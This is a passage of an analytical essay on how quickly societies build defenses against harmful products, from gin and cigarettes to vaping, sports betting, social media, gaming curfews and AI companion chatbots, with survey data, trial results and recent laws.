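Trials give clearer evidence for vaping. In a trial of 886 British smokers who wanted to quit, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned each person to e-cigarettes or to products such as nicotine patches and gum. After a year, 18.0 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the other group. A review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, estimates a lower average benefit of three or four extra quitters per hundred people.

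But 80 percent of the successful quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping at the end of the year, while 9 percent of those in the other group were still using patches or gum. So about 4 percent of the whole e-cigarette group had given up both smoking and vaping, compared with 9 percent of the other group who had given up both smoking and nicotine replacement. People who mainly want to prevent deaths will care more that e-cigarettes helped more people stop smoking, while people who object to addiction itself will care more that fewer people in that group gave up nicotine.

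Restricting e-cigarettes can also keep people smoking. Henry Saffer and colleagues compared Minnesota, which taxed e-cigarettes at 95 percent of the wholesale price, with similar states. They estimated that about 32,400 more adults in Minnesota would have quit smoking without the tax.

The main argument against harm reduction is that vapes attract young people who would never have smoked. Teenagers who vape are several times as likely to start smoking later as those who don't, though some would have smoked anyway, since teenagers who try one risky thing tend to try others. If vaping often led to smoking, youth smoking should have risen during the vaping boom, but the share of high school students who smoked cigarettes fell from 15.8 percent in 2011 to 5.8 percent in 2019, and to 1.7 percent in 2024. Vaping may have replaced smoking for some students.

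Even if vaping rarely leads to smoking, it can still harm people who would otherwise have used nothing. If vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking, each smoker who switches completely offsets the harm to nine of these new vapers. If it does three-tenths of the harm, each switch offsets only about two. Nobody knows the right figure, because vaping is too new for anyone to have seen the effects of forty years of it. For a middle-aged smoker who has failed to quit, switching is almost certainly a good idea. The sensible policy is probably to keep vapes cheaper than cigarettes and easy for smokers to get, but unappealing to teenagers. Flavors make this difficult because they appeal to both groups. ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) reported that the FDA had authorized some flavored e-cigarettes by June 2026.

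### What politics can undo

Governments sometimes dismantle defenses themselves, often for financial reasons. Parliament cut the duty on spirits in 1825 to discourage smuggling, and the need for tax revenue helped end American Prohibition.

New Zealand's 2022 tobacco law would have banned sales to people born in 2009 or later, cut the number of shops selling tobacco by about 90 percent, and removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

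The generational ban would have cost the treasury very little at first, because the first people it covered were still children. Those who stood to gain most from it were too young to vote. The nicotine limit was the most expensive part of the law for the government because it threatened revenue almost immediately, but it also accounted for most of the expected health benefit in a model by Driss Ait Ouakrim and colleagues. Daily smoking in New Zealand had been falling quickly but has since stayed just under 7 percent. The repeal can't be the whole reason, because the nicotine limit would not have begun until 2025.

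Success can make a defense look unnecessary. In April 2025 the US health department laid off the staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health as part of wider cuts. The office had supported state telephone lines for people trying to quit, and had run advertisements in which former smokers described their illnesses. The CDC estimated that these advertisements led about a million people to quit between 2012 and 2018.

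The office had also helped to analyze the yearly student survey. Glantz (2026), in *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA’s permissive policy toward e-cigarettes*, reports that the FDA released the 2025 data on March 4, 2026, without any analysis. The next day, a university center and a company owned by Altria, which also owns Philip Morris USA, each published a summary. Glantz, a longtime critic of the industry, downloaded the data and wrote the kind of report the government used to write. The FDA published its own analysis in June. A new product can spread through a school in a few months, and officials can't respond until they have measured its use.

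Gambling can grow quickly once a defense disappears. A 1992 federal law prevented most states from legalizing sports betting. The Supreme Court struck it down in May 2018 because Congress may not order states to keep something illegal, a reason unrelated to whether betting had become safer. Congress could have regulated sports betting directly but did not, and nearly forty states had legalized it by the end of 2025. States that kept it illegal could lose tax revenue when their residents crossed the border to bet.

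Americans legally bet about $5 billion on sports in 2017, almost all of it in Nevada, and about $150 billion in 2024. Some of this money had previously gone to illegal bookmakers, so total betting grew by less than this. The product has also changed since the old law was written, when betting meant a trip to a casino or a call to a bookmaker. A phone app now offers bets on the next pitch and sends a bonus to a customer who has stopped playing.

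Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues compared states and found that bankruptcies rose by roughly 25 to 30 percent a few years after states allowed online betting. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 43 percent of adults called legal sports betting bad for society, up from 34 percent in 2022. Meanwhile, companies such as Kalshi began offering contracts on sports results in 2025 under federal rules for financial markets, including in states where sports betting was still illegal.

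### Did other habits replace smoking?

Gallup found that 11 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2026, tying its record low, while 17 percent smoked marijuana, tying its record high. The federal survey's figure for cigarette smoking is slightly lower. In 2013, when Gallup first asked its current question about marijuana, 7 percent of adults smoked it and about a fifth smoked cigarettes. Since then, marijuana has gained about as many users as cigarettes have lost. NIH's *Elevated use of cannabis, nicotine among U.S. adults continues into 2025* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another long-running survey.

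We cannot tell from these totals whether people swapped cigarettes for marijuana. For example, among 100 adults, the number who smoke cigarettes might fall from 20 to 11 while the number who smoke marijuana rises from 7 to 17. That could happen if nine people switched from cigarettes to marijuana and one other person started using marijuana. It could also happen if nine people quit cigarettes and took up nothing, while ten who had never smoked cigarettes started using marijuana.

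Each trend also has its own causes. Cigarette smoking began to decline after 1954, decades before any state legalized marijuana. Legalization in many states has since made marijuana easier to buy and probably easier to admit to a pollster. People aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to smoke cigarettes and the most likely to smoke marijuana, which is hard to explain if people are simply replacing one with the other.

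If marijuana replaces cigarettes, smoking should fall faster in states that legalize marijuana than in states that don't. Dhaval Dave and colleagues found that after legalization, marijuana use rose by a few percentage points while tobacco use changed little, with signs of a small decline later in some states. Some substitution is possible, but not enough to explain most of the decline in smoking.

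Gallup's figures imply that vapes and pouches have replaced less than half of the decline in cigarette smoking, even if everyone who uses them would otherwise have smoked. In 1954, 45 percent of adults smoked cigarettes. Now at most 24 percent use cigarettes, vapes or pouches, and that assumes nobody uses more than one. The share replaced could well be larger among people in their twenties, who are much more likely than their parents to vape.

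## How long did the defenses take, and why?

The share of American adults who smoke cigarettes has fallen by about three-quarters since the mid-1950s. Comparing cigarettes with other products helps show whether that was slow, so the table gives the same milestones for five others. A warning counts as serious if it came with evidence or from people in authority. Most of the dates are approximate, and some are judgment calls.

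| Product | Mass adoption | First serious warning | First strong national measure | Peak use | Use halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin (England) | 1690s–1720s | 1726 | 1736 | 1743–1751 | By 1760 |
| Spirits (US) | Early 1700s (rum), 1790s–1810s (whiskey) | 1785 | 1920 | 1820s | By 1850 |
| Cigarettes (US) | 1900–1950 | 1950 | 1971 | 1963 | About 2000 (cigarettes per person), 2005 (share of adults) |
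| Trans fat (US) | By the 1950s | About 1990 | 2018 | Unclear | By 2009 |
| Sugary drinks (US) | By the 1950s | 2001 | None | Late 1990s | Not yet |

The warning date for sugary drinks is the year David Ludwig and colleagues reported that children who drank more of them were more likely to become obese. Dentists had complained about sugar long before. For trans fat, the halving date comes from Hubert Vesper and colleagues, who found that blood levels in white American adults fell by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009.

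The date of a national law is a poor guide to when consumption changed. Americans halved their consumption of spirits about 70 years before national Prohibition, and trans fat had largely disappeared from their diet nine years before the federal ban took full effect. In England, by contrast, gin drinking stayed high through 15 years of strict laws before it collapsed.

### How fast did smoking fall?

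In 1965, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked (CDC, *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, 1999). By 2005, 20.9 percent did (Agaku, King and Dube, *Current Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*, 2014), so the first halving took 40 years. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 9.1 percent (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). If the share fell at a constant proportional rate from 2005 to 2025, it halved about every 17 years (20 × ln 2 ÷ ln(20.9/9.1) ≈ 16.7).

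Most of the apparent acceleration comes from measuring how long smoking took to halve. The smoking rate fell by 0.54 percentage points a year before 2005 and 0.59 afterwards. Because a similar drop is a larger fraction of a lower rate, the proportional decline rose from about 1.8 percent a year to 4.1 percent. *Forty Years of Faster Decline in Cigarette Smoking in California* (Pierce, Messer and colleagues, 2010) found that a straight line fitted the decline well from 1965 to the late 2000s, at 0.53 points a year outside California and 0.74 within it.

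If smoking keeps falling by the same proportion each year, about 6 percent of adults will smoke in 2035, compared with about 3 percent if it keeps falling by the same number of percentage points. Stone and colleagues project 4.9 percent, with a range of 3.5 to 6.6 percent, but they use a survey that gives somewhat lower figures.

The decline was also uneven. Smoking barely changed for most of the 1990s. Between 2005 and 2012 it fell to 18.1 percent, a pace at which halving would take 34 years, but it then halved in the next 13 years. Societies can therefore appear to adapt slowly or quickly depending on whether one cites the 40 years after 1965 or the 13 years after 2012.

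Starting the count earlier changes the result again. Stone and colleagues start with a smoking rate of 56.9 percent in 1955 and find that it halved by 2000 and again by 2021. That starting figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's 45 percent in 1954, and it may cover only men.

### Where the years went

A response lag includes the time it takes for the harm to appear, for someone to detect it, for enough people to accept the finding, for governments or other institutions to act, and for users to change what they do. With cigarettes, almost all of these steps took a long time.

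Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so mass smoking looked fairly harmless at first. In the late nineteenth century doctors knew of only 140 cases worldwide, according to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*. In 1899 the first edition of the *Merck Manual*, a medical handbook, suggested smoking as a treatment for bronchitis and asthma. Even in 1930 the lung cancer death rate among American men was only 4.9 per 100,000, but by 1990 it was 75.6. Gin, by contrast, did much of its damage within hours, and London's magistrates could see drunkenness in the street.

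Detection took longer than it needed to. The physician Isaac Adler suggested in 1912 that smoking might cause lung cancer, but the large studies that made a strong case came 38 years later. The harm was hard to see because most smokers never got the disease, and because so many men smoked that smoking did not set lung cancer patients apart from other men. According to Our World in Data, a research website, only careful statistical analysis made the harm visible. The harm from trans fat was even harder to see because it took the form of additional heart attacks, which were already common. People ate trans fat for most of a century before researchers found the problem.

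Then people had to believe the evidence. Leroy Burney, the US Surgeon General, said in 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, as *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts. It took another official report, seven years later, to get Congress to require even a mild warning on the pack. Cigarette companies spent heavily to cast doubt on the evidence, and addicted smokers had reasons to hope the doubts were justified. People would probably have accepted the evidence sooner if the product had had less money behind it and fewer devoted users. That happened with trans fat, since food companies could switch to other fats and keep selling the same pastries.

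The United States adopted tobacco controls gradually over half a century. Congress banned broadcast cigarette advertising in 1971, but the federal government did not raise its cigarette tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01 until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, or pay for a national antismoking advertising campaign until 2012. A few large companies each stood to lose a great deal from such measures, while the benefits were spread over millions of people, many of whom would not fall ill for decades. Governments also had money at stake. The 1998 settlement with tobacco companies did not require states to spend any of their payments on reducing smoking. In 2013 the states collected $25.7 billion from tobacco taxes and settlement payments and spent 1.8 percent of it on tobacco control, according to Agaku and colleagues.

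Harm to bystanders speeds up this part of the process, because it gives people who don't use the product a reason to demand rules. Nonsmokers won restrictions on smoking in public because of the smell and stinging eyes, before scientists had shown that other people's smoke causes cancer. Drunkenness in the street likewise gave people who didn't drink gin a reason to demand restrictions on it. Drinking soda doesn't harm bystanders, so campaigners for sugar taxes have to argue from children's health and the cost of treatment, which are reasonable arguments but don't make strangers angry.

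### Quitting, dying and growing up

Even after laws and customs had turned against smoking and many smokers had long wanted to quit, addiction slowed the change in behavior. In 2012, 53 percent of smokers and recent quitters said they had stopped for more than a day in the past year because they were trying to quit. Yet between 2005 and 2012 the smoking rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points a year.

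Smoking can also become less common without anyone quitting, as young people decline to start and older smokers die, but this is slow. Suppose adults live for 60 years after turning 18, every age group is the same size and smokes at the same rate, nobody quits, and from now on nobody starts. The smoking rate then falls by a sixtieth of its original level each year and takes 30 years to halve. In reality, many young people kept starting, which slowed the decline, and many older smokers quit, which sped it up.

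By a rough calculation from the CDC figures, about three-fifths of the decline in smoking between the mid-1960s and 1997 came from new generations who never took it up, and the rest came from people quitting. The share of adults who smoked fell by about 18 percentage points. The share who had never smoked rose 11 points, from 44 to 55 percent, so the share who had quit must have risen by about 7 points. This somewhat overstates the contribution of new generations, because smokers die younger, and their deaths also raise the share of people who never smoked.

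The age pattern was similar later on. From 2005 to 2012, smoking fell from 24.4 to 17.3 percent among Americans aged 18 to 24 but did not fall among those aged 65 and over, though relatively few of the older group smoked to begin with. In Norway, 70 percent of men and 66 percent of women born in 1950 had smoked daily at some point, and the share declined across later cohorts, according to *Age- and sex-specific smoking trends by birth cohort in Norway, 1978–2024*. A product with a young, fast-changing group of users might lose them much sooner, since high schools, for example, replace all their students every four years.

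Lung cancer deaths fell about 16 years after smoking did, according to Stone and colleagues, who take the figure from Pierce and colleagues' comparison of California with the rest of the country. Californians began to buy fewer cigarettes than other Americans around 1970, and their lung cancer death rate dropped below that of other Americans in the mid-1980s.

Sixteen years is an estimate for one disease, and other comparisons give different answers:

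- Pierce and colleagues cite an analysis of a century of data in which lung cancer rates followed cigarette sales most closely after 21 years. At a lag of five years there was no correlation at all.
- Among South Korean men, smoking peaked around 1984 or 1985 and lung cancer deaths in 2000, about 15 years later, according to *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea*.
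- In the United States as a whole, cigarette consumption peaked in 1963. The lung cancer death rate peaked in 1989 for men and 1996 for women, as Warkentin, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries*, report. For men that is a gap of 26 years.

A government that judged its tobacco policy by lung cancer deaths alone would have had to wait 15 to 25 years to see them fall. During that time, its opponents could truthfully have said that deaths were still rising.

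### Is it really a hundred years?

Graham's estimate for cigarettes was about 100 years, but different start and end dates give anything from 13 to 120.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made cigarettes go on sale, 1880s | Share of adults who smoke has halved, 2005 | About 120 |
| Cigarettes still mostly a habit of some urban men, 1900 | Men's lung cancer death rate peaks, 1989 | 89 |
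| Strong evidence of harm, 1950 | Share of adults who smoke has halved, 2005 | 55 |
| About half of adults smoke, 1950 | Consumption peaks and begins to fall, 1963 | 13 |

The response lag starts at mass adoption, which had not happened by 1900, when Americans smoked only 54 cigarettes per person. By 1950 about half of adults smoked, according to PBS's *Cigarettes*. If mass adoption came around 1925, midway between those dates, the lag until the smoking rate had halved was about 80 years. Graham's figure is on the high side but defensible.

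The epidemiologist Alan Lopez and his colleagues developed a standard model of the smoking epidemic that also spans a hundred years, in four stages of 25 years each. *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease* explains that the hundred years come from the records of a few Western countries, mainly the United States and Britain. The model adds little support for Graham's estimate because both describe much the same history.

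Other countries have followed different timetables. Among the 48 countries that Warkentin and colleagues studied, men's lung cancer death rate peaked as early as 1970 in Finland and as late as 2010 in Romania. Where both sexes' rates had peaked, women's peaked about 20 years after men's, on average. In 11 countries, including France, Germany and Spain, women's rate had not yet peaked when the data ended. Brazil more than halved its smoking rate in about 21 years, roughly half the time the United States took.

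The hundred years also ended sooner for some people than for others. *Disadvantaged Social Groups and the Cigarette Epidemic* describes how better-educated people tend to take up cigarettes first and give them up first. In 2012, 41.9 percent of American adults whose highest qualification was a GED still smoked, almost exactly the rate for the whole country in 1965. When Graham wrote in 2010 that smoking had become a seedy habit, he was probably right only about the people he knew.

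The figure is most misleading when people treat it as the speed at which customs change. Strong evidence of harm came about 25 years after mass adoption, and until then people had little reason to change their customs. Addiction, industry resistance and the slow replacement of generations account for much of the remaining 55 years. There is no reason to expect the same schedule for a product whose harm is obvious within a year, or whose users can easily stop.

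### Are later responses faster?

It took about 30 years from the first serious warning to halve the use of gin, 65 for American spirits, 55 for cigarettes and at most 20 for trans fat. Americans have not halved their use of sugary drinks in the 25 years since the 2001 warning. These numbers show no clear trend. The quickest response, to trans fat, was also the easiest, because nobody craved it. The next quickest, to gin, happened in the eighteenth century, with help from bad harvests.

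There is a better case that governments now act sooner once they have evidence. The United States banned broadcast cigarette advertising 21 years after the 1950 studies linking smoking to cancer. Denmark restricted trans fat about 13 years after the first strong studies, and Mexico introduced a national tax on sugary drinks 13 years after the 2001 warning. One likely reason is that researchers no longer have to invent and defend their methods, as those who studied smoking did. But these faster responses come from the countries that moved first. The United States took about 28 years to remove trans fat nationally and still has no national soda tax.

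Youth vaping is the strongest example of a fast response. Among American high school students, the boom and most of the decline happened within ten years of Juul going on sale. Parents, schools and regulators already knew that nicotine was addictive and distrusted the companies selling it, so they could skip most of the early stages. This suggests that a society responds faster to a new version of something it has learned to fear. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a society would respond to a product unlike anything people have met before.

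### Do fast defenses break?

National Prohibition cut drinking almost at once, but much of the effect wore off within several years, and the ban itself lasted less than 14. Other abrupt measures were also short-lived. Parliament abandoned the 1736 gin act after seven years, most of the American state bans of the 1850s were gone by 1863, and New Zealand repealed its generational tobacco ban before it took effect.

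A quick defense can last even if customs have had little time to catch up. The rules against trans fat removed an ingredient from thousands of products within a few years, with hardly any sign of a movement to bring it back. Prohibition took effect suddenly after a century of campaigning, but it did not last. Like the 1736 act, it took away something that many people still wanted, which gave others a strong reason to supply it. A slower timetable might have helped these two laws only if people had come to want the product less in the meantime.

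Defenses that were slow to build can lose support too, as the 2025 layoffs at the CDC's smoking office showed. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports that the national smoking rate still reached a record low that year. That is encouraging, but one year is too short to judge the effect of the layoffs, particularly since taxes, smoke-free laws and most people's dislike of smoke remained in place. A custom that people keep in their own homes should survive a budget cut better than a telephone line for people trying to quit.

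### The cases that are missing

All these comparisons rest on a few famous products, most of which are famous partly because a defense eventually formed. Suppose ten harmful products spread at the same time. Five meet an effective defense after 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, and the other five still have none after a century. A historian who studies only the first five will report an average lag of 40 years, although the other five went more than twice that long without an effective defense.

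With alcohol, the choice of case can hide a failure. American spirits look like a success in the table because consumption halved by 1850. But Americans made up the difference with beer, and around 2020 they were still drinking nearly as much pure alcohol per person as before Prohibition. If we count all alcohol and start from Benjamin Rush's warning in 1785, the response is still incomplete after more than 240 years.

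The evidence on smoking has a similar gap. The 48 countries that Warkentin and colleagues studied are mostly rich, and none is in Africa. The poorer countries where most smokers now live are at various points on the same curve of rising and falling deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Lung cancer deaths trace the rise and fall of smoking*. Their lags could be shorter than the American one, since they can borrow American research and policies, or longer, since tobacco companies have had more practice.

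Selection can also make societies look slower than they are. If people try a product, notice that it makes them miserable and stop within a few years, there may be no campaign, law or history book about it. No list of such products exists, so nobody can say how far they would offset the long-running failures.

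## How quickly are societies responding to social media, games and AI companions?

No country has yet halved its social media use, so nobody can measure the full response lag. But governments, schools and families have begun to act, and researchers have tested some of the first measures.

### Gaming curfews in East Asia

From 2011 to 2021 South Korea barred online game companies from serving children under 16 between midnight and early morning. China went further in November 2019, limiting players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

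*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used records of about seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software runs many mobile games. It classed play as heavy in any week when an account was used for more than four hours a day on six days. The average share of accounts with heavy play rose from 0.77 percent in the 11 weeks before China's 2019 limits to 0.88 percent in the 11 weeks after. Around the 2021 limits, the share rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent. The rules probably didn't cause these increases, since heavy play rose as much or more in many other countries in late 2019.

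However, the records didn't include players' ages, so the figures mix children with adults. If children held a fifth of the accounts and were as likely as adults to play heavily, the 2019 rule could have halved heavy play among them and lowered the overall share only from 0.77 to 0.69 percent. Ordinary variation could easily hide a change that small, because the odds of heavy play in a single week after the rule ranged from 0.61 to 1.68 times the odds in a week before it. The study is good evidence against a large fall in heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence about children.

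A survey of children had more favorable results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, questioned 459 rural Chinese adolescents three times in the year after the 2021 limits. Those who had scored as addicted to their phones reported playing 2.6 hours a week at the end, down from 3.5, and their average addiction score fell below the cutoff. The limits may not have caused these drops, because people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, and the study had no group that was free of the limits. Nearly half of the addicted group didn't own a smartphone. Yang and colleagues describe children playing on relatives' phones, registering with a parent's identity card and buying adult accounts, and cite evidence that many turned to short videos instead.

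China responded early to gaming addiction and began developing technical standards against it in 2005. Twenty years later, there is still no convincing evidence that its limits on gaming greatly reduced the time children spend on screens.

### Phones in school

Schools can enforce rules on phones more easily than governments can enforce rules on their use at home. France banned phones for pupils up to about age 15 in 2018, and in 2023 Florida became the first American state to restrict them in class. By the end of 2025, more than 30 states had laws or policies on phones in school. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counted bans in 79 school systems, or 40 percent of those it tracks, at the end of 2024.

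In the best trial so far, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges either to hand in their phones during class or to keep them. The ban raised average grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Weaker students gained more. Students' well-being did not measurably change, but those who had lived with the ban became more supportive of such rules.

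Evidence from schools is less certain but broadly consistent. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large Florida district and compared schools where students had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose sharply in the first year, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. Unexcused absences declined, and test scores improved in the second year, so an evaluation after only one year would have shown mostly the rise in suspensions.

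Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools. Those at schools with strict phone rules used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but not significantly less over the whole week, and their mental well-being was no better. Because the schools had chosen their own policies, the comparison can't rule out a benefit, but it suggests that pupils make up much of the lost time at home. School bans seem to help with learning a little, and there is not much reason to expect them to do more.

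### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed the first national minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, and it took effect on December 10, 2025. Children and parents face no penalties under the law, but platforms that systematically fail to keep out younger children face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In June 2026, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

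The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running a long-term survey. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first results:

| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |

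The law bars young children from holding accounts, but they can still watch, and many had used the platforms without their own account before it began. That helps explain why accounts fell more than use did. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the follow-up covered 803 children aged 10 to 15 and that the 81.5 percent figure has a margin of error of nearly three points. The fall in accounts is therefore clear, but the fall in use is less so. The survey also has no comparison group, since the law covered the whole country at once.

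Most children who had accounts before Australia's ban still had them in March or had made new ones. The regulator blames weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A separate university study found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still on restricted platforms, some through shared accounts, according to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*.

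Companies' own figures sound more impressive. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports the company's count for the first year. But one child can have several accounts and can open another after a removal, so the count doesn't show how many children left.

Some children may have moved to platforms the law doesn't cover. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22 percent of children were using Pinterest, while their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. Nobody yet has good evidence on whether the law has affected sleep, schoolwork or mental health.

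iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable, because the American drinking age of 21 saved lives on the roads even though it reduced teenage drinking only modestly. An age limit can also make it easier for parents to say no. But a drinking age is enforced partly by shop assistants who can see the customer, while platforms have to estimate ages remotely and earn money from the people they are supposed to turn away. The law also faced legal challenges, with hearings set for November 2026.

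### Lawsuits over addictive design

American law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, so families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The case is a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Both companies appealed in July, so the verdict is not final (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury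 verdict over users' social media addiction*).

Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $6 million every 19 minutes, so a single $6 million award will not change how the company designs a feed. If a thousand similar plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $6 billion, and redesigning the feed might be cheaper than paying the awards.

A smoker first sued American cigarette companies in 1954, but no jury awarded damages until 1988, when one gave a smoker's family $400,000. An appeals court overturned that award. Plaintiffs began suing social media companies over addiction in large numbers around 2022, and they waited about 30 years less for a jury award. They may also lose it on appeal.

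### Europe's case against endless feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users since 2023. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and published its first findings on addictive design two years later. It concluded that constantly rewarding users with new videos can put them in "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a fine could reach 6 percent of the worldwide revenue of TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion, based on the company's reported 2025 revenue target of $186 billion.

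In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. Meta could be fined up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). In November the Commission issued further findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

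Enforcing a rule about design requires a good way to measure what the design does. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the risk report that TikTok filed in 2025. TikTok uses software to avoid showing long runs of videos on themes that are harmless once but may hurt when repeated. As evidence that its safeguards work, it reports how many videos it removed for breaking its rules. Those are different videos, so the count can't show whether teenagers still get several sad videos in a row. TikTok also measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by whether they help. The official tar test for cigarettes had a similar flaw.

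Two new proposals would go beyond individual cases. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. This makes them an attempt to defend against a whole class of designs, since a company could not escape the rules by renaming a feature.

The first, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would ban children under 13 from social media and set a minimum age of 15 for opening one's own account. Children aged 13 and 14 could use limited accounts under a parent's for up to an hour a day, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). The act would also restrict infinite scrolling and nighttime notifications for minors. Very large platforms would have to submit plans for an independent audit before launching new features. They would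 also have to show that their services are safe for children, whereas with cigarettes the public had to prove the harm, which took decades.

The second, the Digital Fairness Act of November 2026, would protect adults as well. It would require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. It would also ban any conduct that undermines the new rules and let the Commission add to the list of forbidden manipulative designs without a new law (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This power could matter a lot if designs change every few months.

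Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the act still leaves too much work to users. An option to turn off autoplay helps only people who find it and don't turn autoplay back on later. Still, user controls have some effect. In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) found that people who could set binding limits on their future screen time cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 percent.

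The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both proposals, and either could change a great deal.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI, one of the most popular services, opened to the public in September 2022. A survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that by spring 2025, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families later filed similar suits.

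New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in May 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. California followed in October with SB 243, in force since January 2026. Companies there must:

- tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts;
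- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of a continuing conversation, to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the company could show that the chatbots would not foreseeably cause certain harms. He thought the stricter bill might amount to a total ban. The reminder in SB 243 is a weak protection by comparison, because a teenager who chats for two hours every night never has to see it.

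Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The rules would require providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatens suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The European KIDS Act would disable AI companions for minors by default and forbid them from simulating relationships that could create emotional dependence. The EU's technology commissioner said chatbots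 could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, as reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

In November 2025 Character.AI went further than any of the American laws by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT two months earlier. Companies can act within weeks, though these two did so while facing lawsuits and new legislation. They can reverse their decisions just as quickly, and a teenager who loses access to one service can look for another that doesn't check ages.

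### How long did the first laws take?

The table uses the United States because it has comparable surveys. Mass use means more than half of teenagers used the product, though the figure for social networks covers only teenagers who were online.

| Product | Mass use among teenagers | First state law on harm to users | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social networks | 2006 | 2023 (Utah) | 17 |
| Smartphones in class | By 2015 | 2023 (Florida) | At least 8 |
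| AI companions | By 2025 | 2025 (New York) | About 0 |

If we count from the launch of Character.AI instead, the last figure is a little under three years. Either way, legislators responded to AI companions much faster than they had to social media.

Lawmakers responded faster to AI companions than to social media partly because they were ashamed of having been slow the first time, and several said so. A suicide is also a more urgent reason to pass a law than a gradual loss of sleep. And people saw AI companions as a new version of social media, which they already distrusted, just as they had seen vaping as a new version of smoking.

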